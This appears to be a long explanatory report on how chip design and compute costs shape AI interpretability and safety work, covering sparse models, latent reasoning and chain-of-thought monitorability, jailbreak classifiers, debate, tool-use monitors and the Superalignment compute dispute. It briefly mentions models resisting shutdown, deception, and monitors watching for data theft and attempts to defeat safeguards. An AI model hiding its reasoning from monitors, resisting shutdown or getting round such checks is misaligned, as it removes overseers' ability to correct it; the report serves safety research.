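| Training computes a gradient for every weight, including the zeros | Training method | Approximate the selection or spread it over many steps |
| The optimiser keeps records for every weight | Training method | A different optimiser |
| Models start dense and lose weights slowly | Training method | Remove weights sooner |
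| Many neurons stop responding | Training method | Better ways to restart them |

In tests by Gao and colleagues, general-purpose cores beat Tensor Cores only when fewer than 1% of the weights were non-zero. A chip designed for scattered weights would do better, but the team argues that it could never fit in as much arithmetic as a chip designed for dense weights, because it would need extra wiring to send each weight to the right place.

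Such a chip would help much more with running a model than with training it. A finished model with one non-zero weight in 1,000 could in principle skip 99.9% of its weight multiplications. Training needs three matrix products per layer, and only two of them use the sparse weights. The third has to cover every weight, because training must identify which zeros should become non-zero. Skipping the first two products would therefore make this arithmetic at most three times faster, which is small compared with a gap of 100 times or more. Difficulties with optimisation account for most of the remaining training compute.

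Gao and colleagues think the optimisation problems can be solved. Their estimate also partly reflects unfinished software, because they postponed much of the work on fast kernels so that they could change their experiments quickly. Even so, they think that unstructured sparse networks are unlikely ever to match the efficiency of dense ones and that training a frontier model this way is infeasible.

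Size is another obstacle. Making a model wider while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed improved both its loss and its circuits, but the team struggled to go beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights without losing interpretability. DeepSeek-V4, by comparison, uses 49 billion parameters for each token. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a November review, still lists scaling interpretable models as an open problem.

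Gao and colleagues suggest building an interpretable model about as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, to learn which circuits to look for in larger ones. They also trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and passed the change across a bridge, the dense model became much more likely to write the other mark. A similar edit on a second task had a weaker effect. A developer could apply this method to a narrow but important behaviour, such as deception, without having to explain the whole model. The team has so far tested it only on small models and simple coding tasks.

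### Localised architectures

GPUs exchange large amounts of data quickly, which makes it practical to train densely connected networks. In *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures*, Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026) argue that if communication were slow, designers would have to build more localised models, in which each part does more work by itself and interacts less with the others. They expect such models to be easier to interpret.

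They argue by analogy with two older kinds of model. A generalised additive model adds up a separate function of each input. It might predict a house's price as f(size) + g(age), and anyone can plot each function to see its effect on the price. A decision tree applies one simple rule at a time, such as whether the house is larger than 100 square metres. Both kinds compete well with neural networks on small tables of data, but not on images or language.

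The argument is weakest where it infers interpretability from slow communication. Seet and colleagues concede that the brain, their main example of a slow and localised network, is hard to interpret. They attribute this to biological neurons computing functions that don't match the ones people use in mathematics, but a chip with more complex nodes could have the same problem. They also cite a network that became more modular because its training penalised long connections between neurons. Those neurons had positions only in software, so localised models don't require slow hardware.

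DeepSeek's experience also counts against the argument. Slow links between chips led the company to divide its model differently among them and to limit where tokens could be sent, but the weights inside each expert stayed dense.

A small experiment suggests that the number of neurons matters more for interpretability than the speed of communication. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories. Each feed-forward layer had 8,192 neurons, but only eight could be active for any token. A language model then described what activated each neuron and used the description to predict when the neuron would respond. Its predictions were right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for neurons in a dense model with the same loss and 50% for guessing. When the team compressed a sparse layer into a dense one, each dense neuron mixed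 about 150 of the original neurons.

The sparse model needed eight times as many neurons per layer as the dense model to reach the same loss. The extra neurons take up memory and arithmetic, so hardware can affect interpretability. Slower links wouldn't reduce the memory or arithmetic those neurons need.

Seet and colleagues also compare possible hardware for localised models. They find that analogue electronics are too similar to GPUs in what each node can compute, while the more promising electrochemical and molecular machines are still speculative. They don't expect companies to switch for interpretability unless the new hardware also saves energy.

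### Interpretable designs that fit the chip

*Sparse CLIP* (Qin, Venhoff and colleagues, 2026) widened the final layer of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, to 55,296 numbers, the most that would fit on GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory. Fewer than 1% of the numbers were active for a typical input, and the active features were easier to interpret than those found in an ordinary CLIP model after training. Interpretability doesn't always reduce accuracy, at least in image models. The sparse model averaged 75.6% on six image classification tests, against 75.1% for the dense one, though it was worse at finding the right image for a caption (43.7% against 45.5%).

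The parity transformer, described in *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (Mack, Tou and colleagues, 2026), is designed to avoid this memory limit. It forces the input to each feed-forward layer through a sparse list of features. Normally, a model would learn a direction for each feature and fetch it from memory. Each direction is a list of 1,024 or 2,048 numbers in the paper's models. The parity transformer instead calculates most directions from the feature's index. It writes the index in binary and, for each entry in the direction, counts the ones in a chosen set of positions. The entry gets a plus sign if the count is even and a minus sign if it is odd.

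Feature 6, for example, is 110 in binary. An entry based on the first two digits is positive because both are ones, while an entry based on the first and third is negative because only one of them is. If the sets of digits are chosen well, the directions of different features barely overlap. The model also searches its features in stages, considering only those related to the ones already selected, and the GPU can do this search as an ordinary dense matrix product.

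Mack and colleagues trained models with 205 million and 1.3 billion parameters and measured how many more tokens they needed than dense models to reach about the same loss:

| Model | Extra tokens | Extra time per token | Total training cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 205 million parameters | 9.4 times | 1.47 times | About 14 times |
| 1.3 billion parameters | 6.7 times | 1.22 times | About 8 times |

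The paper gives a range of 8 to 14 times for the larger model, but its own measurements put that model at the lower end. These figures are for the two-stage versions. A three-stage version of the smaller model took 2.06 times as long per token as the dense one.

The hardware problem is nearly solved at this scale. The 1.3-billion-parameter parity model takes only 22% longer per token than the dense model, while learned directions would have made it more than three times as slow and increased its size to 4.5 billion parameters. Most of the remaining overhead comes from the model needing 6.7 times as much training text, a ratio that a faster chip wouldn't change.

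The interpretability results are mixed. The team compared the parity model's features with those from sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to re-express a finished model's activations as a few active features. On three standard tasks, changing the model's answer took fewer edits to parity features than to autoencoder features. But a language model's explanations of the parity features were less accurate, scoring 0.796 compared with 0.859 and 0.891 for two kinds of autoencoder. The design also leaves attention unchanged.

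### Finding sparse structure in dense models

Researchers can avoid the cost of training a new model by looking for simpler structure in one that already exists. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, approximate a dense weight matrix W as the product of two sparse ones:

> W ≈ A × B

Each column of A and the matching row of B form a small unit that reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. Researchers can switch off one unit at a time to see whether a behaviour depends on it. The method matched the accuracy of other replacement methods with less than 1% of their data. The team replaced all 48 attention and feed-forward matrices in the smallest GPT-2, with some further training, but only one matrix in a 27-billion-parameter model.

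Dense models may also be easier to interpret than superposition suggests. Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, find that ordinary feed-forward neurons can be used to describe a model's computation as sparsely as features from sparse autoencoders. If this holds widely, hardware that favours dense models has hindered interpretability less than the comparison with weight-sparse models implies.

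But a simpler replacement can reproduce a model's answers without following the same steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this in a toy model whose true computation is known. Transcoders are networks that learn to imitate parts of another model using sparse features. In this test, they replaced a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts, which gave the right output but misrepresented how the model computed it. A model designed to be sparse avoids this problem because its features are part of the computation, but researchers can still misread those features, as the criticism of OpenAI's circuits shows.

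### Why long reasoning appears as text

Many models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before answering a hard question. People or other models can check these steps for mistakes or signs of bad intentions. The transformer's structure makes writing out steps useful to the model.

A 32-layer transformer passes each token through 32 layers, however hard the problem is. Layer 10 can use what layer 9 calculated for earlier tokens, but not what layer 20 calculated for them. The network therefore can't complete a chain of dependent steps much longer than its depth in one pass. To continue, it has to write a token, which enters at the first layer and starts another pass.

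This restriction also makes parallel training possible, because no layer has to wait for the previous token's final result. Classical recurrent networks give up that parallelism, but they can perform thousands of dependent steps over a 4,096-token text without writing any of them down. Mamba-2 can't, because it uses a simpler update rule that allows parallel training but not such long chains of steps. Accelerators favoured architectures with few sequential steps, which have to write out intermediate steps as text to do long calculations.

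This is an inference from how the architectures work. Nobody has trained a large classical recurrent network on the same data to test whether less of its reasoning would be visible. Models also learn from worked solutions written by people, which makes them more likely to write in steps whatever the hardware. Visible text is also only a partial record of a model's reasoning, because a transformer can solve easier problems within its layers, and its text may leave out or misrepresent the reasons for its answer.

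### Latent reasoning

In latent reasoning, a model keeps its intermediate steps as lists of numbers instead of turning them into words. Coconut, one of the best-known methods, feeds the network's final internal state back in as the next input. This state can carry much more information than text. One token from a vocabulary of 128,000 holds at most 17 bits, while a state of 7,168 numbers, the size in the larger DeepSeek-V4, takes up about 115,000 bits in 16-bit format. A model can't use all those bits, but it doesn't have to reduce each step to a single token.

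Latent reasoning, as in Coconut, makes training less parallel. With written reasoning, every token is available in advance, so the chip can process them all at once. With Coconut, the chip has to calculate each latent step before it can begin the next. Even in reinforcement learning, where the model generates its own answers, a finished written answer is fixed text that the chip can process all at once when updating the weights. Latent steps change whenever the weights change, so the chip has to recalculate them in order.

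*Unlocking the Working Memory of Large Language Models for Latent Reasoning* (2026) estimates that a competing latent method took about 2.5 times as much compute to train as its own single-pass method on small Llama models, and ten times as much on GPT-2. Some of the difference came from longer training, so sequential steps don't explain all of it.

Papers disagree on how well latent reasoning works. *Latent-GRPO* (2026) calls it a strong alternative and cites CODI, a method that matched written reasoning on school mathematics problems. *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (2026) finds that earlier methods, including CODI, fell further behind written reasoning as models grew.

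That paper's solution is a looped transformer, also called a recurrent-depth model, which runs the same layers several times. Running eight layers four times takes as much arithmetic as running 32 layers once, but the model stores only a quarter as many weights. This design suits accelerators better than Coconut does because the chip can refine all the latent steps together in each loop. A looped model with 3 billion parameters matched written reasoning and finished the reasoning phase 2.5 times faster on mathematical expressions and 6.9 times faster on reasoning in ordinary language.

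Other results show why developers might give up readable text. In *From Chain-of-Thought to Loops*, a 2026 paper on looped latent reasoning, a model matched written reasoning on two coding tests while completing the reasoning phase about 42 times faster. Total throughput rose by only 9.2%, so the main benefit was shorter waits for users. *RecGPT-V3 Technical Report* (2026) describes a recommendation system that replaced about 2,840 written reasoning tokens with 10 latent ones and kept similar scores. For a 70-billion-parameter model on eight H100s, at the minimum of 5.2 milliseconds per token given earlier, writing 2,840 tokens would take about 15 seconds, while ten sequential steps would take about 0.05 seconds.

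Hardware therefore gives developers reasons both for and against written reasoning. Parallel training favours it, but limited memory bandwidth makes it slow to generate. This slowness matters more as developers spend more of their compute on long answers, and looped models reduce written reasoning's advantage in training.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak et al., 2025) warned that the chance to oversee models through their written reasoning is fragile. Developers could lose it by adopting latent reasoning or by training an ordinary transformer in ways that make its text less readable or less closely tied to its actual reasoning. In September 2026, OpenAI reported reduced monitorability in GPT-6 Astra. Korbak et al. recommend that developers consider monitorability when they choose architectures and training methods. Anyone comparing latent and written reasoning would then need to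 consider the effort of replacing the lost oversight, as well as accuracy and speed.

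## What safety techniques cost to compute

Safety techniques differ in how much compute they need and in what kind. Some run more of the same dense matrix products as ordinary training. Others need things an accelerator doesn't provide, such as petabytes of disk space or a search that splits into irregular cases. A technique's compute profile covers how much arithmetic it does and of what type, how much memory and data movement it needs, and when it needs them. Weight-sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times the compute of dense ones, but most safety techniques add far less.

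### Filtering the training data

A model can't easily explain how to make a biological weapon if it has never read about the subject. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering the training data.

The filter has two stages. First, a program running on ordinary CPUs searches for words on a blocklist, such as "pathogen", and clears about 92% of documents. ModernBERT, a small language model, then processes the rest and removes those it classifies as dangerous. ModernBERT used 0.83% as much arithmetic as training the main model. This arithmetic depends on the amount of text, so for a model ten times larger trained on the same text, the share would be about 0.08%.

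These percentages understate how much chip time filtering used. The filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 H100s, or 2,880 chip-hours. Training one model took about 2.3 × 10^22 operations (six per parameter per token), which would need roughly 16,000 chip-hours if the H100s ran at 40% of their peak speed. Filtering may therefore have used 18% as much chip time as training. A single H100 at full speed could do ModernBERT's arithmetic in 53 hours, so the 80 chips must have spent most of the run idle or running far below their peak speed.

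Filtering therefore fits the hardware poorly, but this matters little because the run would cost less than $10,000 at $3 per chip-hour. A company could also do the keyword search on cheaper machines before renting any accelerators.

The filtered models kept their general abilities. They also resisted attempts to teach them the missing knowledge for up to 10,000 steps of further training, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after pretraining. However, they could still use dangerous information in the prompt.

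Testing whether a filter works takes much more compute than running it, because it requires pretraining a new model on the filtered text. A run of 16,000 chip-hours would occupy an academic's four H100s for more than five months.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training searches for something that makes the model misbehave, then updates the model to behave well despite it. O'Brien and colleagues compared their filter with a version called latent adversarial training, which searches for small changes to the model's internal activations that bring out unwanted behaviour. It takes four search steps before each update.

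A search step changes only activations, so it can skip computing weight gradients, which takes one of the three matrix products in an ordinary update. Four search steps and an update take 4 × 2 + 3 = 11 products instead of 3, or about 3.7 times as much arithmetic. O'Brien and colleagues updated only small matrices attached to a frozen model. This reduces an ordinary update to about two large products and raises the ratio to about 5. These are operation counts, and actual running times could differ.

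The fivefold increase in compute applies only to the stage that uses adversarial training. If that stage normally takes 2% of a model's training compute, adversarial training raises the total by 8%. Using it throughout pretraining would multiply the compute needed for the whole run.

Nearly all of this work is dense matrix multiplication, which suits the hardware, so limited results are a bigger obstacle. Adding latent adversarial training to another safeguard made little difference overall, although it helped against some attacks. O'Brien and colleagues left out a related method, TAR, partly because it needed a lot of compute, but also because it had resisted tampering poorly and damaged the model's other abilities in earlier tests.

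### How Anthropic's classifiers became cheaper

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and check its inputs and outputs. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a system in which one language model checks each prompt and another checks the reply as it is generated. The second classifier updates its estimate of harm at every token, so it can stop a reply before it is finished. Anthropic trained both classifiers on artificial examples generated from written rules about what the model may discuss.

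In automated tests, the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) from 86% to 4.4%. They increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%, and the share of ordinary requests it refused rose by 0.38 percentage points.

Most of that extra computation is similar to work the main model has already done, because a separate classifier processes the same conversation again with its own weights. A classifier with a quarter as many parameters as the main model needs about a quarter as much arithmetic per token.

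In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues looked for ways to reuse the main model's calculations. In one version, they retrained only the model's last layer as a classifier, which added about 4% to the compute required. It slightly outperformed a separate classifier that added 25%. They also tried linear probes, which multiply the model's activations by a list of learned weights and add up the result. A probe added about 0.1% and performed about as well as a separate classifier that added 2%. The compute figures for the last layer and the probe are illustrative, because Anthropic keeps the model's design secret. The researchers also hadn't tested either method against people trying to defeat it.

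Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, did run such tests on a series of complete systems:

| System | Compute, relative to the earlier design | Serious weaknesses found per million attempts | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and reply | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
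| Small classifier first, larger one if needed | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, larger classifier if needed | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

Reading the prompt and reply together made the system more robust, but it took more compute because a larger model now had to read the replies. The third system reduced compute by sending only about 10% of traffic to the larger classifier. Much of the saving came from a newer version of that classifier, which needed a third as much compute as the previous version.

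In the third system, the small first-stage classifier used about 77% of the compute because it read all the traffic. The final system replaced it with a probe that uses almost no compute, which left the other 23%. The probe also passed on only 5.5% of traffic instead of 10%, which cut that remainder to about 13% of the third system's compute. Multiplying the third system's 27.8% by 0.13 gives roughly the 3.5% in the table.

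The probe needs so little compute because it reuses activations the model has already computed. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe takes about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, over 20,000 times as many.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports a final overhead of roughly 1% for traffic to Claude Opus 4.0. This fits the table, since 3.5% of 23.7% is 0.8%. The percentage depends on the model being protected, so the same classifier would probably add more than 1% to a model that takes less compute to run, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, on which Anthropic tested the final system. Anthropic also reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the table's comparison of the two designs shows a much smaller drop, from 0.073%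 to 0.050%.

All of these measurements come from Anthropic, and the tests covered only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Even so, the overhead fell by more than 95% in about a year without a new kind of chip. The first classifiers were ordinary language models that already ran well on existing chips, and the savings came from avoiding unnecessary computation.

### What a percentage of every answer costs

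If a service spends $1 billion a year answering users, a safety check that adds 1% to that spending costs $10 million a year, and one that adds 24% costs $240 million. Filtering the data for a $100 million training run, at 0.83% of the run's cost, would be a one-time expense of $830,000.

If T is the cost of training, A is the yearly cost of answering and L is the number of years a model stays in use, then

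> one-off cost = share of training × T
>
> recurring cost = share of answering × A × L

If a model costs $100 million to train (T) and $1 billion a year to run (A) for two years (L), a check that adds 1% to the cost of every answer costs as much as a 20% increase in training. For a research model that costs only $1 million a year to run, the 24% check would cost $480,000 over two years, less than the filter. Recurring safeguards therefore cost the most on popular models, where they also protect the most people.

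Recurring checks have other disadvantages. Some delay the reply, and when chips are scarce, the checks use capacity that could serve paying customers. Managers can also reconsider the expense every few months and cut it, whereas the money for a finished training run is already spent. But a company pays for recurring checks while the model is earning revenue, and can limit them to risky traffic. It has to pay one-off costs before it knows whether the model will sell, and the work involved can delay the release.

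Software security offers a rough guide to how much overhead companies accept. According to *GPT Conjecture* (2019), a paper about protecting ordinary programs, defences that slow a program by more than 10% tend not to be widely adopted, and successful ones usually slow it by less than 5%. By that standard, Anthropic's first classifiers added too much overhead, while the new ones add little. Cunningham and colleagues also say that the original system's compute overhead and refusal rate made it harder to deploy.

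The compute overhead developers will accept isn't fixed, though, and may be higher when they think the possible harm is serious enough. *Exstill* (2026) reports that Anthropic deployed Constitutional Classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, months before it published the version with 1% overhead.

### Debate and monitoring by other models

In debate, two copies of a model argue for opposite answers, and a judge (a person or another model) decides which is right. The method relies on false arguments being easier to expose than to defend. It requires many more tokens but no unusual operations.

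Suppose a model gives a 500-token answer, and two debaters then argue about it for three rounds, each writing 500 tokens per round. The debate adds 3,000 tokens, six times the length of the answer. For the 70-billion-parameter model on eight H100s discussed earlier, the answer takes at least 2.6 seconds. The debate takes at least another 7.8 seconds, even if both debaters write at the same time, because each round has to wait for the previous one. Judging the debate takes less time because a model can read the transcript in one parallel pass.

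Using debate in reinforcement learning would add to the time spent generating text, which is already the slowest part of training. In Iso and colleagues' first set-up, if every answer were debated and each debate were six times as long as the answer, each step would take about 804 seconds more, making it more than five times as long. A developer could instead debate a sample of answers, and debating 1% of them would increase generation by only 6%.

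Nobody seems to have published how much compute debate uses in a commercial system. The closest figure comes from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which describes how the company monitors models that use tools. Classifiers inspect the model's activations at every token and pass suspicious cases to increasingly powerful models, which examine its actions and any available reasoning. OpenAI estimates that this adds roughly 20% to the compute used by the work being monitored, although the figure varies a lot between tasks. In the system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says it has extended similar monitoring to all tool use by outside customers, and that this takes significant compute.

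OpenAI's system uses about twenty times as much compute as Anthropic's, though both start with checks on activations that require little compute. OpenAI's monitors have to follow long sequences of actions and look for several kinds of misconduct, including data theft and attempts to defeat safeguards, while Anthropic's classifiers look for a narrower range of content. OpenAI's system was also new, and its compute use may fall as Anthropic's did.

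### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders, which re-express a model's activations as a small number of active features, depend on data that ordinary training never has to store. They work in two steps:

> features = threshold(E × activations)
>
> reconstruction = D × features

The autoencoder learns the matrices E and D, and the threshold sets weak features to zero. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the number of active features. The main model's weights don't change, but the model has to process billions of tokens to supply the activations.

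For *Gemma Scope* (2024), Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained more than 400 autoencoders on Gemma 2, a family of open-weight Google models. The autoencoders covered three points in every layer of the two smaller models. Storing the activations from one point in the 9-billion-parameter model for 8 billion tokens took about 100 tebibytes, or nearly 14 kilobytes per token. A token stored as its vocabulary number takes at most 4 bytes, so the activations are over 3,000 times as large.

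The project stored about 20 pebibytes and used more than 20% as much compute as training GPT-3. Google DeepMind (2024) also puts the project's compute at about 15% of that used to train the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2.

Lieberum and colleagues stored the activations rather than regenerating them for each autoencoder, because storing them for 10 to 100 days was typically at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them once. Saving compute this way requires fast disks. Eight of Google's TPU v3 chips processed a batch of 4,096 tokens in 45 milliseconds, so the disks had to supply over a gigabyte per second for a single autoencoder. The team built shared servers that read the data once and passed it to several training jobs.

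Once the data arrived, training used the hardware well. The chips reached about 50.8% of their peak speed, so a perfect fit would at most have doubled the training speed. At the measured rate, training one autoencoder on 8 billion tokens takes about a day on the eight chips. The total compute is high because the project trained many autoencoders on many layers.

Some of the arithmetic is still wasted, because most of the features that D multiplies are zero. OpenAI's kernels, described in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), skip those zeros and can reduce compute by up to a factor of six. The first multiplication, by E, has to stay dense, as in Cetin and colleagues' sparse layers.

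*Gemma Scope 2* (2025), Google DeepMind's larger follow-up project for the Gemma 3 models, reports about 110 petabytes of stored data and more than a trillion trained parameters. Some of the new tools follow features across several layers. In the accompanying technical paper, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) explain that the arithmetic for these tools would normally grow with the square of the number of layers. Sparse kernels reduce this to roughly linear growth, but the number of parameters still grows with the square. The team trained one such tool, the cross-layer transcoder, only for the models with 270 million and 1 billion parameters.

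Cost therefore limits how much of a model researchers can cover. But McDougall and colleagues also say there is no agreed way to measure an autoencoder's quality, and they list as an open question how the method compares with simpler ones on practical tasks. Cheaper storage wouldn't answer that question, although it would let more groups work on it.

### Influence functions

If a model says it doesn't want to be shut down, a researcher may want to know which training texts led it to say so. Influence functions estimate how the answer would change if a particular text had counted slightly more in training:

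> influence of text z on answer q ≈ g(q) × H⁻¹ × g(z)

Here g(q) is the gradient for the answer, and g(z) is the gradient for the training text. H describes the curvature of the loss, meaning how the gradients change as the weights change. H has a row and a column for every weight, so for a model with 7 billion weights it would have 4.9 × 10^19 entries, far too many to store.

Researchers therefore use an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats each weight matrix separately and replaces its curvature with two smaller matrices and a set of corrections. For a d × p weight matrix, these take up d² + p² + dp numbers. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) puts this at about 3 times the size of the attention weights and 5.25 times the size of the feed-forward weights. If feed-forward layers hold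 two-thirds of a 7-billion-parameter model, the approximation needs about 63 gigabytes in 16-bit numbers, compared with 14 for the model itself. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) notes that even this approximation adds significant computation and memory.

Preparing the approximation takes two forward and backward passes over a sample of training data, plus some matrix calculations. Researchers can reuse the result for later questions, but they still need a separate gradient for each text they want to examine. Ordinary training never calculates these separate gradients because it adds up the contributions of a whole batch in one matrix product.

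Computing gradients for every document in the training set would take about as much arithmetic as training the model again. Storing them is also impractical because each gradient is as large as the model. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the gradients for 5 million documents would fill 70 petabytes at 16 bits per number. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) calls the full calculation intractable and instead uses a sample of 5 million documents for models with 7 and 35 billion parameters.

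*Usable XAI* (2024) reports that estimating the curvature of a 13-billion-parameter model from 500 training samples could take hours. Calculating the influence of 500 samples on one answer then took about 3 minutes on eight A100s. At that rate, 5 million samples would take almost three weeks per answer, although researchers can reduce the time per answer by handling many answers in one pass over the data.

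Computing a separate gradient for each text can use the hardware efficiently. For a text of 512 tokens and a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix, the product that gives the gradient has an arithmetic intensity of about 410 operations per byte, above the H100's break-even point of 295. Short texts use the chip less efficiently, but the main difficulty is the number of texts, since even a better-suited chip would have to process all of them.

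### Formal verification

Formal verification aims to prove that a network behaves well on every input in a defined set, while testing can show this only for the inputs someone tried. A typical property to prove is that an image classifier gives the same answer as long as no pixel changes by more than a small amount.

If a verifier can determine which neurons in a ReLU network will output zero, it can treat the network as a linear function, which is easy to analyse. When a neuron could be either zero or positive across the permitted inputs, the verifier may have to split the problem into two cases. Thirty such neurons could produce 2^30 cases, or about a billion.

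The verifier calculates limits on the network's output for each branch and drops any branch that those limits show is safe, so some branches end quickly while others keep splitting. This uneven work suits CPUs better than GPUs, which work best when thousands of threads do the same thing. Many exact solvers run on CPUs, though some tools use GPUs to calculate the limits for many branches at once.

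*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) lists times of about 6 to 17 seconds for a series of problems from one benchmark, where the tools found an input that broke the property. Finding such an input can end the search early, while a proof has to rule out every case, so the times are a poor guide to how long a proof takes.

Networks with verified properties remain far smaller than leading language models, and better hardware would help only modestly. If every undecided neuron doubles the number of cases, a chip 1,000 times faster can handle only about ten more undecided neurons in the same time. Better methods of eliminating cases could help more.

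For language models, verification faces a more basic obstacle that faster chips won't remove, which is that nobody can precisely define most of the properties that matter. A limit on how much each pixel can change is precise enough to verify, but "never help anyone build a weapon" is not. A developer could substitute a condition that a computer can check, for example that a classifier never rates the model's answers as harmful. A proof of that condition would not rule out harmful answers that the classifier misses. Verification may still be useful for narrow properties of small components.

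### Compute profiles compared

If poor hardware fit were the main obstacle to these techniques, a better-suited chip would make most of them much cheaper to run. The table's last column gives a rough judgement of how much difference such a chip would make. Influence functions and verification have no single overhead figure, because the compute they need depends on the question.

| Technique | Limiting resource | Cost | When the developer pays | Effect of better hardware fit |
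|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | CPU time, accelerator time for a small classifier | 0.83% of training arithmetic, but perhaps 18% of chip time | Once per data set | Large saving on a small bill |
| Adversarial training | Arithmetic | About 3.7 to 5 times the stage that uses it (calculated) | Once per model | Small |
| Separate run-time classifiers | Arithmetic and memory for a second model | 23.7% in Anthropic's first version | Every answer | Small |
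| Probe with a classifier for suspicious cases | Compute for the cases passed on | About 1% | Every answer | Small |
| Debate | Memory bandwidth and waiting time | Six times the answer's tokens in the example | Every debated answer | Faster generation, as for any long answer |
| Monitoring of tool use | Compute for reading long records | About 20% at OpenAI | Throughout training and use | Small |
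| Sparse autoencoders | Storage and disk speed | About 20 pebibytes and 15% of the compute used to train Gemma 2 9B | Once per model | At most double the training speed |
| Influence functions | Separate gradients, memory for curvature | 3 minutes for 500 texts on eight A100s, after hours of preparation | Preparation once, then every question | Small for long texts |
| Formal verification | Irregular search | 6 to 17 seconds for some problems on one benchmark | Every network and property | Small for large networks, none without a precise property |

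## Whether safety techniques are neglected because of compute

Most safety techniques need more compute but not a different kind of chip. An argument that hardware causes their neglect therefore has to rest mainly on the price and supply of chips. It has three premises:

1. Some safety techniques need additional compute, or a kind that accelerators provide badly.
2. The people who would develop these techniques can't get that compute at a price they can bear.
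3. This cost explains why the techniques get so little effort, more than low promise, a lack of researchers or a weak commercial incentive does.

The first premise is true, although the extra compute ranges from about 1% for a probe to a factor of 100 or more for weight-sparse models. The other two are harder to establish.

### Low effort and neglect

A technique is neglected if it receives less effort than its expected value per unit of cost would justify. An expensive technique can therefore get very little effort without being neglected. OpenAI estimates that a weight-sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train as an ordinary model of similar ability. If the ordinary model costs $100 million to train, the weight-sparse one would cost $10 billion to $100 billion, and few people would call it neglect if no company built one.

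Neglect usually requires a gap between what a technique is worth to everyone and what it is worth to its developer. If V is the technique's expected value to society, K its cost, and s the share of the value that the developer captures, then

> worth developing: V > K
>
> actually developed: s × V > K
>
> neglected: V > K > s × V

Suppose a technique is worth $50 million to society and the company that develops it captures 10% of that, or $5 million.

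| Cost of developing it | What the company does | Is the technique neglected? |
|---|---|---|
| $3 million | Develops it | No |
| $20 million | Declines | Yes |
| $80 million | Declines | No, because it costs more than it is worth |

In the middle row, the cost of compute could be the cause of the neglect, because the company would have gone ahead at $3 million. But the weak incentive is equally responsible, because the company would also have paid the $20 million if it captured half of the value, which is $25 million. The third premise requires choosing between causes that often work only in combination, so it helps to look for cases in which one changed and the other didn't.

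### Superalignment

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over four years. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team. They planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one, then scale up its work with vast amounts of compute. To get there, they would use AI systems to help evaluate other AI systems, automate the search for bad behaviour, and deliberately train misaligned models to check that the team's methods could catch them.

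Most of this plan consisted of training and running language models, which GPUs do well, so nothing in it obviously called for unusual hardware. The team needed a larger share of the chips OpenAI already had.

The promise covered 20% of the compute OpenAI had "secured to date" in mid-2023, however much the company bought later. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units, used 100 units in the first year, and then doubled its use every year. Spreading the team's 20 units evenly over four years would give it 5% of the company's compute in the first year and about 0.6% in the fourth. The promise was also vague about timing. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, an investigation for Fortune, cites a source who said that nobody told the team how to read the promise, which could have meant 20% every year, 5% every year, or 1 to 2% at first with most of the compute in the last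 year.

OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after Sutskever and Leike left. Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and sometimes "struggling for compute". About half a dozen people familiar with its work told Fortune that the team never got close to 20%. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute in between. These sources said the company's leaders routinely rejected the team's requests.

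The rejected requests are better evidence of a compute shortage than the missed 20%. A team of about 25 people might not have been able to use a fifth of OpenAI's chips, so it could have received far less and still had enough. But the team requested compute for experiments it wanted to run and was turned down. One source said the shortage blocked its more ambitious ideas, although it published experiments on using a weaker model to control a stronger one.

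OpenAI didn't respond to Fortune, and neither did the two executives whom the sources linked to the rejections. Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Greg Brockman, the president, replied to Leike publicly, thanking him and writing that safety work had to keep up with the stakes of each new model. As Kahn describes it, they put much more emphasis on testing models in development than on theoretical approaches to controlling future ones. This suggests that the team's allocation was also small because OpenAI's leaders expected less from its research than Leike did.

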